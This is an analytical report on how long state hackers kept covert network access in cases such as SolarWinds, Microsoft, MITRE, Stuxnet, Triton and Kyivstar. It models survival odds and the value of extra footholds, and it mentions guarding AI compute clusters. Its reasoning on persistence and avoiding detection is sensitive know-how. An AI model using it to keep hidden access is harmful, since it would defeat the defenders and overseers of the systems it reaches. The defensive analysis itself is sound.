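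The intruders were more careful once inside a network, often using separate control servers for each victim. But they had reached all these victims through the same backdoor, so investigators could still link the intrusions.

A shared backdoor also becomes riskier with each victim. If every victim had an independent 1 per cent chance each month of discovering the backdoor and tracing it to the update, an intruder with one victim would have a 92 per cent chance of lasting eight months. With 100 victims, the chance would be about 0.03 per cent. The real monthly chance was presumably much lower than 1 per cent, since the operation did last about eight months. The added risk may also explain why the intruders would use the backdoor against fewer than 100 of the 18,000 customers who had downloaded it.

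FireEye's publication revealed the backdoor to all the victims at once, but it did not remove the intruders from every network. The intruders routinely deleted their backdoors once they could log in like ordinary users. A customer who switched Orion off could still have had an intruder with valid passwords, and each victim had to find out for itself whether it did.

The same group had also been in some networks long before the update. DomainTools cites the security company Volexity, which found that the intruders had gone "undetected for several years" in several incidents. Their stay in FireEye's very well-guarded network lasted no more than eight months, but they could not have used the update to enter it before spring 2020, so a stay of several years was impossible there. The difference therefore does not show that FireEye's defences cut the stay from years to months.

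FireEye also had some luck. Two other SolarWinds customers had already reported problems that SolarWinds now thinks may have been related. SolarWinds investigated the first report with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the backdoor. If FireEye had ignored the alert about the phone, the operation might have continued well into 2021.

### Microsoft's test account

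Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for the Russian group behind the SolarWinds attack. In late November 2023, the group got into Microsoft by password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. The account it opened belonged to an old test environment, but the account's permissions let the group read the email of senior leaders and staff in the security and legal departments.

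Schneier (2024), in *Microsoft Executives Hacked*, calls this "nutty" and asks how a test account had access to executives' email and why it lacked two-factor authentication, the kind of check that exposed the intruders at FireEye. Microsoft had plenty of security expertise but apparently had not applied one of the most basic protections to the test account.

CPO Magazine reports that Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and cut off access the next day. If "late November" means roughly the last ten days of the month, the dwell time was between 43 and 53 days, the shortest of the five cases. Microsoft later said that the group had also reached source code and internal systems, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems*. The first account had therefore understated the intrusion, and the safest reading is that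 Microsoft closed the route it knew about on 13 January.

The intruders at Microsoft began by searching for what the company knew about Midnight Blizzard. Those at Kaspersky had also been interested in the company's investigations of other state hackers. An intruder who can read the security team's email may learn of an investigation early enough to move to another foothold, which makes that email among the most useful things to steal from a well-defended organisation.

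### MITRE's research network

Intruders got into NERVE, an unclassified network that MITRE and its partners use for research and prototyping. It was MITRE's first major incident in fifteen years, according to Dark Reading's *MITRE ATT&CKED* (2024). MITRE attributes the intrusion to the Chinese state.

The attackers entered MITRE's NERVE network on 31 December 2023, according to Anvilogic's *MITRE NERVE Cyberattack Report*. MITRE (2024) says that they used two zero-days in an Ivanti VPN appliance, which let them bypass two-factor authentication. They then used a stolen administrator account to reach the VMware servers that ran NERVE's virtual machines, where they installed backdoors including BRICKSTORM. Anvilogic reports possible links to UNC5221.

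The two flaws became public on 10 January 2024. MITRE followed government and manufacturer advice to upgrade, replace and harden the appliance, but admitted that this was not enough, according to ThreatDown's *MITRE breached through Ivanti Connect Secure vulnerabilities*. The intruders had already spent ten days in the network and no longer depended on the flaws. On 11 January they were preparing to copy data out, and on 19 January they did so, according to SecurityWeek.

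MITRE discovered the intrusion in April and made it public on 19 April, so the dwell time was between 92 and 110 days. The attackers had taken the data on day 19. MITRE then took all of NERVE offline after the discovery, SecurityWeek reports. A research network is easier to take offline than one that customers depend on.

### F5's development systems

F5 detected intruders on 9 August 2025 and disclosed the intrusion in a filing on 15 October, summarised in SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025). F5 said the intruders had had "long-term, persistent access", which could mean six months or several years. The filing gives no entry date, so it does not establish a dwell time.

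Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025) cites people familiar with the F5 breach who blame Chinese state hackers, and Lowenstein Sandler's *F5 Security Incident BIG-IP Source Code Theft Spurs Urgent Actions* notes an attribution to a China-based espionage group. If the intruders stayed for 393 days, the average for BRICKSTORM cases, they arrived in July 2024, but this is only a guess based on other victims.

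The intruders had reached the systems on which F5 develops BIG-IP, its main product line, and taken part of the source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed. Large companies and government agencies use BIG-IP devices, often on the edge of their networks, so details of unfixed flaws could give an intruder new zero-days to use against them. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reports that a senior American official warned of potentially "catastrophic" compromises.

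Independent reviewers found no sign that the intruders had altered F5's source code or build process. At SolarWinds, intruders with similar access went on to alter the product. According to Security Affairs' *A sophisticated nation-state actor breached F5 systems, stealing BIG-IP source code*, F5 had seen no further unauthorised activity after containing the intrusion.

### Whether stronger defences shorten dwell time

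The table sets out the five cases, with separate rows for SolarWinds and FireEye.

| Victim | Entry | Discovery | Dwell time | End of access | What exposed the intruders | Way in | What they reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 2014, probably by November | Early 2015 | About 4 to 8 months | No exact date; audit unfinished in June 2015 | A prototype detection product | Employee in a small regional office | Research and product development |
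| SolarWinds | January 2019 or earlier | 12 December 2020 | At least 23 months | By May 2021 | Warning from outside | Unknown | Email and the systems that build Orion |
| FireEye | Spring 2020 or later | Late November 2020 | "Several months", at most about 8 | No exact date | Second phone on an employee's account | Update from a supplier | Its own security tools |
| Microsoft | Late November 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 43 to 53 days | 13 January 2024 for the known route | Microsoft's security team | Old test account | Executives' email, internal systems and source code |
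| MITRE | 31 December 2023 | April 2024 | 92 to 110 days | April 2024, when MITRE took the network offline | Suspicious activity | VPN appliance | Unclassified research network |
| F5 | Unknown | 9 August 2025 | Unknown ("long-term") | By 15 October 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Product development systems |

Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage cases in 2025 was 122 days. Microsoft and MITRE found their intruders sooner, while Kaspersky probably took about as long or longer. FireEye may have taken more or less time. SolarWinds took more than five times the median, but it was a software maker not known for hunting spies, and the table includes it mainly because the attackers reached FireEye through it. Judging by these cases, a first-rate security team appears to shorten dwell time by a few weeks at best.

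A well-defended organisation can have a longer median dwell time than a poorly defended one because it eventually finds careful intruders, whom the poorly defended one often misses. Suppose two companies each have five careless intruders and five careful ones. The well-defended company finds the careless intruders after 10 days and the careful ones after 200, so its median dwell time is 105 days. The other company finds the careless ones after 30 days and never finds the careful ones, so its median, which only counts detected intrusions, is 30 days. Judging the companies by their medians would be unfair to the first company's security team, which found both kinds of intruder sooner.

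Well-defended companies are also likely to face better attackers. The intruders at Kaspersky used up to three zero-days, which Costin Raiu, the company's research director, thought must have cost a great deal. An intelligence service has little reason to spend that much on breaking into a town's water department when it can use a year-old flaw in the department's firewall. If attackers match their effort to the target, dwell times can be similar across organisations even though good defences make each intrusion harder and more expensive.

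The sample also includes only intrusions that were disclosed. Kaspersky published its intrusion on principle and presumably also because its customers would have been angry to learn of it from someone else. F5 reported its intrusion to the stock-market regulator. An organisation that catches a state intruder on the second day may not need to tell anyone, so the fastest detections are probably missing. The five cases here are famous because the intruders got deep into the networks, and several involve the same attacker.

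A fairer test would compare organisations that the same attacker entered with the same tools in the same months, and the SolarWinds campaign comes close to this. The intruders used the same backdoor to enter fewer than 100 organisations, including the US departments of State, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security. A security company among the victims discovered the intruders and traced them to a SolarWinds software update. This is the best evidence in these cases that strong defences shorten dwell time, though it rests on a single discovery.

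Much of FireEye's advantage lay in its response to the alert. Other organisations also receive warnings about newly registered phones, but few could have assigned 100 people to one and searched a supplier's software until they found the cause. An ordinary company might have removed the phone, reset the employee's password and closed the case, leaving the backdoor in place.

Strong defenders can also act quickly once they discover an intrusion. Microsoft closed the route it had found in a day. By contrast, the FBI saw Snake traffic at Victim-E again four years after warning the owner. Good defences may therefore shorten access lifetime more than dwell time, but this is hard to check without firm eviction dates for Kaspersky, FireEye and F5.

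### Ways in through test systems, suppliers and appliances

No intruder in these cases is known to have broken straight into the most closely guarded part of the network. Microsoft's intruders used an old test account, FireEye's came through a supplier, MITRE's came through a VPN appliance, and Kaspersky's began with an employee in a small office far from headquarters. How the intruders got into SolarWinds and F5 is unknown or undisclosed.

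Only the Microsoft account was plainly neglected. MITRE maintained its appliance as the official advice recommended, FireEye installed a validly signed update from a reputable company, and the infected computers at Kaspersky were fully patched. More diligence would have closed the route into Microsoft but probably not the other three, which depended on flaws or tampering that the victims had no ordinary way to know about.

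Starting outside the most closely guarded systems did not hold intruders back for long. At Kaspersky they got from the small office to unreleased products, and at Microsoft they got from the test account to executives' email. At MITRE the only known damage was to the research network, which was separate from the organisation's other work. An organisation that closely guards one valuable system, such as a cluster of AI compute, also has to know which suppliers, test accounts and appliances can reach it. That list is usually longer and less complete than the list of people allowed to access the system.

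## Access held for sabotage from Natanz to Kyivstar

The intruders at Kaspersky, Microsoft and F5 wanted documents and code, which they could start copying as soon as they found them. A saboteur may have to wait for an order, and the access must still work when it comes. Enough is public about four sabotage operations and one shelved plan to examine how long the attackers had been inside and whether their access still worked.

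The evidence for these cases is uneven. Outside experts have published technical reports on the attacks on Iran's centrifuges and Ukraine's power grid, and American prosecutors have described the attack on a Saudi refinery. The dates for the attack on the Ukrainian phone company Kyivstar come mostly from one security official. Public knowledge of the shelved plan, Nitro Zeus, comes from journalists' interviews with people who worked on it.

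### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet was a program that sabotaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz in Iran. It was discovered in July 2010, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Stuxnet has been attacking Iran since 2005*, and researchers at first thought it was about a year old. In early 2013, Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5 The Missing Link* reported an older version, in circulation by November 2007. (Symantec dates only the start of development to 2005.) The sabotage may therefore have gone on for 32 months before anyone outside the operation knew of it.

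The older version, Stuxnet 0.5, closed valves that fed gas into the centrifuges. It spread only through the project files that engineers use to program Siemens controllers, and Symantec found that it exploited no flaws in Microsoft's software. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), it attacked only six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in a module and took over the monitoring system so that operators saw nothing wrong. The institute does not know why the attackers limited the attack to a third of the groups, but says they could have damaged many centrifuges this way without making the operators suspicious.

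In mid-2009 the attackers switched to a version that interfered with the centrifuges' speed. It also spread much more aggressively and exploited more software flaws, according to ABC News' *Cyber Superweapon Stuxnet Even Older Than Thought* (2013). Researchers discovered Stuxnet about a year later. The earlier, quiet version went unrecognised for more than five years, although eWeek reports that someone had submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service in 2007. Researchers probably recognised it only because they already knew its successor.

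Wider spreading gave more people a chance to notice Stuxnet, but it may not fully explain the exposure. Mazetti and Sanger (2016), in *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict*, attribute the operation to the United States and Israel and mention evidence that Israel had rushed out a version without testing it properly, which led to the exposure. They put the damage at 1,000 centrifuges and a temporary disruption of production. A thousand centrifuges is about a third of the machines in one module. They give no date for Iran's recovery, and it is unclear how much of the damage, if any, came from the older version.

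The attackers used this access rather than holding it in reserve, sending in one refined version of the malware after another even though the plant's systems had no internet connection. The 32 months therefore measure how long sabotage can be mistaken for bad engineering, not how long an idle implant lasts.

The older version's programmers had set it to stop infecting computers on 4 July 2009, but Symantec still detected a few dormant copies around the world in the year before its 2013 report. These had survived in old project files long after they were of any use to the attackers.

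### Nitro Zeus and the implants in Iran

Nitro Zeus was an American plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed and a war followed. Mazzetti and Sanger learned of it from military and intelligence officials and from research for the documentary *Zero Days*. The White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence director's office declined to comment. Nobody has published a Nitro Zeus implant or named a network that contained one.

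The plan began under President George W. Bush and grew in 2009 and 2010. At its height it involved thousands of people and cost tens of millions of dollars. It included placing implants in Iranian networks, and the National Security Agency's hacking unit was responsible for breaking into a vast number of networks and staying in them. The government shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear deal. SC Magazine's *U.S. drew up scenarios for Iran cyberattack in case of military aggression* dates the start of planning to around 2009. If the first implants went in then, some of this access had to remain available for about six years.

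As with APT1 and Snake, that is the age of the programme, not necessarily of any single implant. The size of the effort suggests that holding so much access at once took constant work. Mazzetti and Sanger note that most American war plans sit on a shelf and are updated every few years. The written part of Nitro Zeus could be kept that way, but the implants could not go that long without maintenance.

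The implants were never tested in an attack, and even if they had worked, the results might have fallen short. The planners admitted that they had only a sketchy knowledge of how Iran's networks fitted together, and they had trouble predicting what else would fail if they attacked.

American intelligence agencies had a separate plan to put a worm into Fordo, an enrichment site inside a mountain, to destroy the circuits that powered its centrifuges. It is unclear how they meant to get in. Under the nuclear deal, Iran then removed two thirds of the centrifuges and began converting the site to other uses. Any access the agencies had to those machines became worthless without an Iranian security team having to find it.

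In *What Do We Do In the Aftermath of a Planned Cyberattack*, Lin (2016) doubts that the United States told Iran after the deal where the Nitro Zeus implants were. He writes that it may have erased them but more likely left them in place. If so, they became covert access that anyone had less reason to maintain.

### Triton at Petro Rabigh

In 2017 intruders put malware called Triton on the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. These controllers shut equipment down when conditions become dangerous. With them disabled, an accident or a second attack could have released toxic gas or caused an explosion. American prosecutors have charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over the attack.

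#### Three possible entry dates

Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), a technical study based on public reports, says the intruders entered the office network through a badly configured firewall by May 2017. The indictment's account also starts that month, according to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. But Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) reports that Rob Lee of Dragos said they had been inside since 2014.

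FireEye's investigators said the group was in the target's networks for almost a year before it reached the computer used to program the safety controllers, according to Computer Weekly's *Triton industrial malware group still active*. The intruders reached that computer at Petro Rabigh around 29 May 2017, which would put their entry in mid-2016, between the other two dates. Tripwire applies FireEye's figure to a second victim instead. That fits less well with Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attacks Another Victim* (2019), which reported that the intruders at the second victim were still working their way towards the industrial network.

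The dates are compatible, since "by May 2017" is only the latest possible entry. But Lee's statement is the only source for entry in 2014, and FireEye separately dated the group's activity to 2014 from its tools. The group's age may have been confused with the length of its stay at Petro Rabigh, as with other long-running programmes. The intruders were in the network for at least three months before the August shutdown, probably for more than a year and possibly for more than three years.

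#### Two accidental shutdowns

The attackers had far less time with the safety controllers. Within a week of reaching the engineering computer, they accidentally tripped one controller and stopped the refinery for seven days. Engineers attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault. Schneider Electric, which makes the controllers, says the controller lost its memory when disconnected from power, so the company's laboratory had no evidence of an attack. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the later response, blames an inadequate investigation. CyberScoop reports that the investigation covered the mechanics and engineering but not cybersecurity.

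The intruders therefore kept their access for two more months. On 4 August they tripped six controllers, and this time the refinery was down for ten days and investigators found Triton. According to the indictment, a fault in the malware caused the trip. Sources told E&E News, an American energy news service, that the intruders had not meant to trip the controllers and wanted to keep their access until the right moment.

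Petro Rabigh is the clearest public case of saboteurs preparing to wait. They lasted about 67 days after reaching the engineering computer, and might have lasted much longer with better-tested code. But they could hardly have tested the code fully without the plant's own equipment, and every test on that equipment risked another shutdown.

Triton also depended on details that the owner could change. It worked on only one controller model running one firmware version, and it could overwrite a controller only if staff had left it in programming mode. An upgrade or a change of mode could have disabled Triton without removing the intruders' access to the office network. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* notes that Schneider issued a patch after the attack.

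When Petro Rabigh tried to lock the intruders out by changing its passwords and sending login codes to employees' phones, they changed the phone numbers on file so that the codes came to them. According to the indictment, the hacking continued until September, which suggests that the intruders kept some access for weeks after they were discovered.

Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, which looks much too low. E&E News gives the company's annual sales as more than $9 billion, or about $1 million an hour, and the August shutdown lasted ten days. Even if only part of the complex stopped, the loss was probably many times larger.

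### Ukraine's power grid in 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers struck three Ukrainian electricity companies within half an hour, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a technical report by the security training institute SANS and the power industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, calls these the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause blackouts. It draws partly on the American government's alert, ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016).

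The attackers got in through infected email attachments more than six months before the blackout. SANS and E-ISAC start their timeline in March 2015, about nine months before it. The attackers then stole passwords, probably abandoned their first footholds, and logged in like ordinary staff. The remote connection from the office network to the control network apparently required only a password, and nobody seems to have been monitoring the control network.

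The attackers spent much of the time learning how to operate three different programs, because each company used its own to run its grid. They also wrote malicious firmware for the devices that pass commands to the substations. SANS and E-ISAC are highly confident that the attackers tested their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment. The report rates this long reconnaissance as the attackers' greatest strength, ahead of any of their tools.

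On the day of the attack, the access worked at all three companies. The attackers took over the operators' workstations and opened circuit breakers at at least 27 substations. They then wiped computers and ruined the devices that carried remote commands, so the operators could not close the breakers remotely.

The attackers prepared for nine months, but the blackout lasted only a few hours because staff could still run the grid by hand. Two months later, the companies were still working under constraints. The attackers had also destroyed part of the route they used to reach the substations. A spy would have had no reason to do that, but a saboteur can delay the victim's recovery by disabling the controls.

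### Kyivstar in 2023

Early on 12 December 2023, attackers wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off some 24 million users. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at the Ukrainian security service (SBU), said in an interview that the attackers had been inside since at least May and had probably had full access since at least November (Balmforth, 2024, *Russian hackers were inside Ukraine telecoms giant for months*).

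If the hackers got in during May, they held their access for 195 to 225 days before using it, though they may have had full access for only a few weeks by then. According to The Record, Vitiuk said investigators could see how the hackers had gained higher privileges step by step, which would have gone much faster with an insider's help.

A Kyivstar spokesperson denied that the hackers had had access for months, Kyiv Post reports. A senior Ukrainian security official, Serhii Demediuk, told Kyiv Post that the authorities had warned the company of threats five months before the attack. Kyivstar has an obvious interest in claiming a shorter intrusion, but Vitiuk was speaking only 15 days after the attack, while his investigators were working with wiped machines, so his estimate of "at least since May" could be revised to an earlier or later date.

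Kyivstar's customers had no service for two days. Its parent company, VEON, published *Kyivstar restores services in all categories* (2023) a week after the attack, and the chief executive reported full restoration on 20 December. According to The Record, VEON later said that waiving customers' fees had cost far more than the technical repairs.

*GRU hackers who attacked Kyivstar identified*, a statement from the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU), attributes the attack to Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit. By wiping the network, Sandworm also gave up access that Vitiuk thinks would have allowed it to locate phones and intercept text messages. It attacked on a day without a major missile strike, although the loss of communications would have mattered more during one. Vitiuk could not explain the date and suggested that "maybe some colonel wanted to become a general."

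The attackers carried out one successful attack on Kyivstar after at least seven months' work. SSU says they had hoped to strike several times in a row and keep people disconnected for as long as possible, but that it helped Kyivstar stop the later attempts.

### How long attackers held their access

| Target | Entry | Use | Discovery | Effect | Recovery | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
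| Natanz | Probably by late 2007 | From about late 2007 | July 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges destroyed | No date; production "temporarily" disrupted | Technical reports on the code; press account of the operation |
| Iranian infrastructure (Nitro Zeus) | Unknown, perhaps from 2009 | None known | Press report in February 2016 | None | – | Press account of secret plans |
| Petro Rabigh | Between 2014 and May 2017 | June and August 2017, by accident | August 2017 | Two emergency shutdowns | 7 days and 10 days | Technical study of public reports; indictment; responders |
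| Ukraine's grid | About March 2015 | 23 December 2015 | Same day | 225,000 customers without power | Hours; limits on operation for at least two months | Technical report; American government alert |
| Kyivstar | By May 2023 | 12 December 2023 | Same day | 24 million users without service | 2 days for basic service, 8 for all of it | Ukrainian security official, disputed by the company |

The Ukrainian grid and Kyivstar are the two cases in which attackers built up access and then used it for one big attack. They had held it for about nine months in the grid and seven at Kyivstar. The access might have lasted longer if the attackers had not chosen to end it.

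The intruders spent those months stealing passwords, learning unfamiliar systems and moving towards the machines they wanted to break, rather than waiting. None of these cases shows that someone planted access, left it alone for years and then used it successfully. Petro Rabigh might come close in length if Lee's date of 2014 is right, but those intruders were also working their way in.

A spy in Kyivstar's network could have begun collecting useful information in May, but the saboteurs may not have had the access they needed until November. At Petro Rabigh, that gap may have been years. The time attackers spend in an office network, such as Volt Typhoon's five years, doesn't show how long they have had access they could use for sabotage.

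Sabotage usually gives the intruder away, but Stuxnet is the exception. Its attackers could continue because centrifuges break anyway and the monitoring system showed nothing unusual. Engineers at Petro Rabigh also mistook the first shutdown for a breakdown. An attacker who is content with damage that looks accidental may be able to use the same access repeatedly. This approach would not help an attacker who wants to black out a region at the start of a war, because the victim is certain to investigate.

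### Access lost before anyone used it

Like the incident-response figures, these cases leave out access that ended unnoticed. Suppose a military installs 100 implants for a future war and 80 have stopped working by the time it orders their use. The public may hear only about the 20 that worked and conclude that planted access is reliable.

Attackers are known to have lost such access in a few cases. Vitiuk told Balmforth that about a year before the interview Sandworm had broken into another Ukrainian telecoms operator, which he did not name. The SBU discovered the intrusion because it was itself inside Russian systems, so greater care on the operator's network would not have kept the intruders hidden from it. FireEye also found the Triton group at its second victim before any known disruption there.

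Other access seems to have ended without ever being used for sabotage. The Department of Justice alleges that officers of Russia's FSB broke into energy companies between 2012 and 2017, partly by hiding malware in software updates, and infected more than 17,000 devices. In one later case they reached the business network of a nuclear plant operator in Kansas, though not its control systems. The department says such access would have let Russia cause damage "at a future time of its choosing" but describes no resulting blackout or shutdown.

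The sample also omits access that attackers are still holding for use in a war, as American officials fear Volt Typhoon is doing, so overall it could be biased in either direction.

By April 2019 Dragos had seen the Triton group in the early stages of attacks on about a dozen companies, but had no evidence that it had used Triton or any other disruptive malware in those attacks. Petro Rabigh is the group's only victim known to have shut down.

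## What the cases imply about surviving for years

The durations in this table run from two weeks to about six years. Some describe a typical case, some describe a single victim, and others are the longest stay investigators found among many victims.

| Case | Duration | Type of figure | Kind of network | What ended the access or the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Mandiant cases, 2025 | 14 days | Median | All kinds | Discovery |
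| Mandiant's espionage cases, 2025 | 122 days | Median | All kinds | Discovery |
| APT1 | 356 days | Mean of 91 victims | Office networks | Not reported |
| APT1, longest stay | At least 1,764 days | Maximum | Office network | Not reported |
| BRICKSTORM | 393 days | Mean, probably of about five cases | Appliances and virtual servers | Discovery, sometimes after the intruders had deleted the backdoor |
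| BRICKSTORM, CISA's victim | At least 510 days | Single case | Internal servers | Not reported |
| Volt Typhoon | At least five years | Maximum | Office networks of infrastructure companies | Not reported |
| Littleton | 262 to 289 days | Single case | Small utility | FBI warning, then a rebuilt network |
| Snake at Victim-A | About six years after discovery | Single case | Organisation helping the FBI | Still infected in early 2022, with the owner's consent |
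| Salt Typhoon | More than three years | Maximum | Network equipment, owner unnamed | Not reported |
| Army National Guard | Nine months | Single case | One state's military network | Not reported |
| Kaspersky | About 4 to 8 months | Single case | Security company | Its own prototype detector |
| SolarWinds | At least 23 months | Single case | Software maker | Warning from outside |
| FireEye | At most about 8 months | Single case | Security company | Alert about a second phone |
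| Microsoft | 43 to 53 days | Single case | Test account that led to executives' email | Its own security team |
| MITRE | 92 to 110 days | Single case | Research network | Suspicious activity |
| F5 | Unknown ("long-term") | Single case | Product development systems | Undisclosed |
| Natanz | About 32 months | Single case | Plant with no internet connection | Discovery after Stuxnet spread widely |
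| Petro Rabigh | 3 months to more than 3 years | Single case | Refinery | Faulty malware that stopped the plant |
| Ukraine's grid | About nine months | Single case | Three electricity companies | The attackers' own attack |
| Kyivstar | 195 to 225 days | Single case | Phone company | The attackers' own attack |

Nitro Zeus is missing because nobody has documented one of its implants. Most of the durations are dwell times, but a few, such as APT1's, measure how long access lasted. The calculations below treat both as access lifetimes because there is too little data on access lifetimes alone. Every model here illustrates what would follow if its assumptions were true, and none is a forecast for a real network.

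### What the long stays have in common

Four stays in the table certainly lasted more than three years. Three of them were each the longest that investigators found in a campaign with many victims. The fourth, Snake at Victim-A, lasted that long because the owner agreed to leave it in place.

There is no evidence in any of the four cases that the attackers planted access and then left it alone. APT1 came back periodically and added backdoors as it spread. Volt Typhoon repeatedly copied the same victims' password databases, and the FSB reinfected machines within days of losing them. Public accounts of Salt Typhoon's longest stay do not cover how often the group returned.

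Most of the long stays were also in places where the owner could see very little, such as appliances, routers and the networks of small utilities. The four organisations with strong security teams and known entry dates (Kaspersky, FireEye, Microsoft and MITRE) all found their intruders within about eight months. This is a small sample, and F5 might be an exception, but it did not publish an entry date.

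As far as anyone has reported, routine maintenance did not end any of the stays in the table, but intruders who lose access that way rarely appear in reports.

The figures for Kyivstar and Ukraine's grid are minimums, because the attackers ended that access themselves.

### Survival at a constant rate

The simplest model of survival uses a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that intruders lose access they still have. If the rate is constant, access that is three years old is as likely to end tomorrow as access that is a day old. The share of intrusions that survive to time t is then S(t) = exp(−t/m), where m is the mean lifetime.

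The table applies this formula to Mandiant's espionage median of 122 days, the 393-day BRICKSTORM mean that Yoder and colleagues report, and the lifetime an intruder would need for a 90 per cent chance of lasting five years.

| Assumed lifetime | Survive one year | Survive three years | Survive five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 122 days (mean of 176) | 13% | 0.2% | 0.003% |
| Mean of 393 days | 39% | 6% | 1% |
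| Mean of 47 years | 98% | 94% | 90% |

The last row shows how demanding "reliable for five years" is. Intruders could lose access in only about 2 per cent of cases a year, compared with 60 per cent at the BRICKSTORM mean. Hardly any firewall or server stays in service for close to 47 years.

Dwell time can overstate or understate how long access lasts. Suppose discovery takes 393 days on average, and routine maintenance separately ends 30 per cent of footholds a year. Adding the two rates cuts the mean lifetime to 284 days and the chance of lasting five years from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. When an eviction fails, access lasts longer than the dwell time because it continues after discovery.

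There is some evidence that one group's stays, those of APT1, ended at a roughly constant rate. They averaged 356 days across 91 victims. At a constant rate, the longest of 91 such stays should be around 1,800 days, and the longest Mandiant found was at least 1,764. A stay of nearly five years therefore needs no special explanation, even though the group's average was under a year. This is a weak test, because it relies on one extreme value and the average leaves out 50 victims, some of whom may have had the longest stays.

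### Why a constant rate misleads

Mandiant's overall caseload does not fit a constant rate of detection. In 2024 the median dwell time was 11 days, and 7.5 per cent of intrusions lasted more than a year. With that median, if every intrusion had faced the same constant risk of detection, only about one in ten billion would have lasted that long.

We can estimate a rough rate of discovery from the distribution Mandiant published for that year if we treat all the cases as having begun together. In the first week, defenders discovered about 8 per cent of the remaining intrusions each day. The daily rate fell to 1.7 per cent for the rest of the first month, 0.7 per cent from then until six months, 0.3 per cent from six months to a year, and 0.2 per cent after that. An intruder who had lasted a year was about one-fortieth as likely to be found on a given day as one who had just arrived.

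Intruders may become safer as they settle in, but the detection rate among those who remain can also fall over time when no individual intruder becomes any safer. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) shows this effect in populations of people, animals and machines. One of its examples is released prisoners, who reoffend less often the longer they have been out. This could be because there are two groups, the reformed and the incorrigible, each with a constant risk of reoffending. The incorrigible soon go back to prison, so the people still free after a few years are mostly reformed, and the overall rate falls towards theirs.

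Footholds probably differ at least as much in how long they last. Mandiant's statistics combine criminals who announce themselves after five days with spies on unmonitored routers. Even among spies, the target matters. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, a study by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues for the American military, found that minor software updates arrived every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems.

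Suppose that 90 per cent of footholds last 60 days on average and the other 10 per cent last 3,390 days on average, and that footholds within each group end at a constant rate. The overall mean is still 393 days (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 3,390), but a foothold's chances of survival are very different.

| | One constant rate | Mixed footholds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lifetime | 393 days | 393 days |
| Median lifetime | 272 days | 48 days |
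| Survive one year | 39% | 9% |
| Survive three years | 6% | 7% |
| Survive five years | 1% | 6% |
| Chance that access already one year old lasts four more | 2% | 64% |

Most of the mixed footholds are gone within two months. Those left after a year are nearly all from the durable tenth, and they are hard to remove. A defender can't tell from the mean alone which of these two situations applies, and this matters to anyone who has just found a year-old implant and wonders how many others there are.

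The mixture of short-lived and durable footholds suits an intruder who has many targets and does not mind which of them remain open. With one foothold in each of 100 networks, the intruder could expect about six to last five years. But a saboteur who needs one particular plant has only a 6 per cent chance of keeping access that long, because nobody can tell on the first day which footholds are durable. A foothold's age later gives some indication of its durability, provided the intruder is willing to check that it is still there.

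The 10 per cent and the 3,390 days are invented, and Mandiant's record suggests they overstate how long intrusions survive. Between 2018 and 2024, at most 11 per cent of the intrusions that had passed one year also reached five, and in 2022 none did, whereas the mixture implies 64 per cent. The record includes only discovered intrusions, so very durable ones could be missing. Among known intrusions, though, the rate of loss after the first year looks much closer to the constant 393-day model than to a durable tenth that lasts for nine years.

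### Extra footholds

An intruder can improve the odds of keeping access by holding several footholds in the same network, as the BRICKSTORM operators did. If each has a 6 per cent chance of lasting five years and they fail independently, the chance that at least one of three survives is 1 − 0.94³, or 17 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent would take 38 footholds.

Multiple footholds in a network are unlikely to fail independently, because the discovery of one can expose the rest. Suppose a single foothold has a 20 per cent chance of surviving five years of maintenance and a 30 per cent chance of staying hidden, which together give it a 6 per cent chance of lasting. With three footholds, the chance that at least one survives maintenance rises to 49 per cent. But if finding any one of them leads to the eviction of all three, then all three must stay hidden, and the chance of that is only 2.7 per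 cent. The intruder's combined chance is then 1.3 per cent, which is lower than with a single foothold.

The result reverses if maintenance is the main danger. If the chance of staying hidden is 90 per cent and the chance of surviving maintenance is 6.7 per cent, a single foothold again has a 6 per cent chance of lasting five years, while three have about a 14 per cent chance. Extra footholds therefore help most on machines that nobody searches but that technicians regularly replace.

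Somebody else's mistake may also expose an intruder. A careful spy can lose every foothold because a ransomware gang broke into the same company and prompted an investigation. Mandiant found more than one hacking group in 17 per cent of its investigations in 2023 and 27 per cent in 2022.

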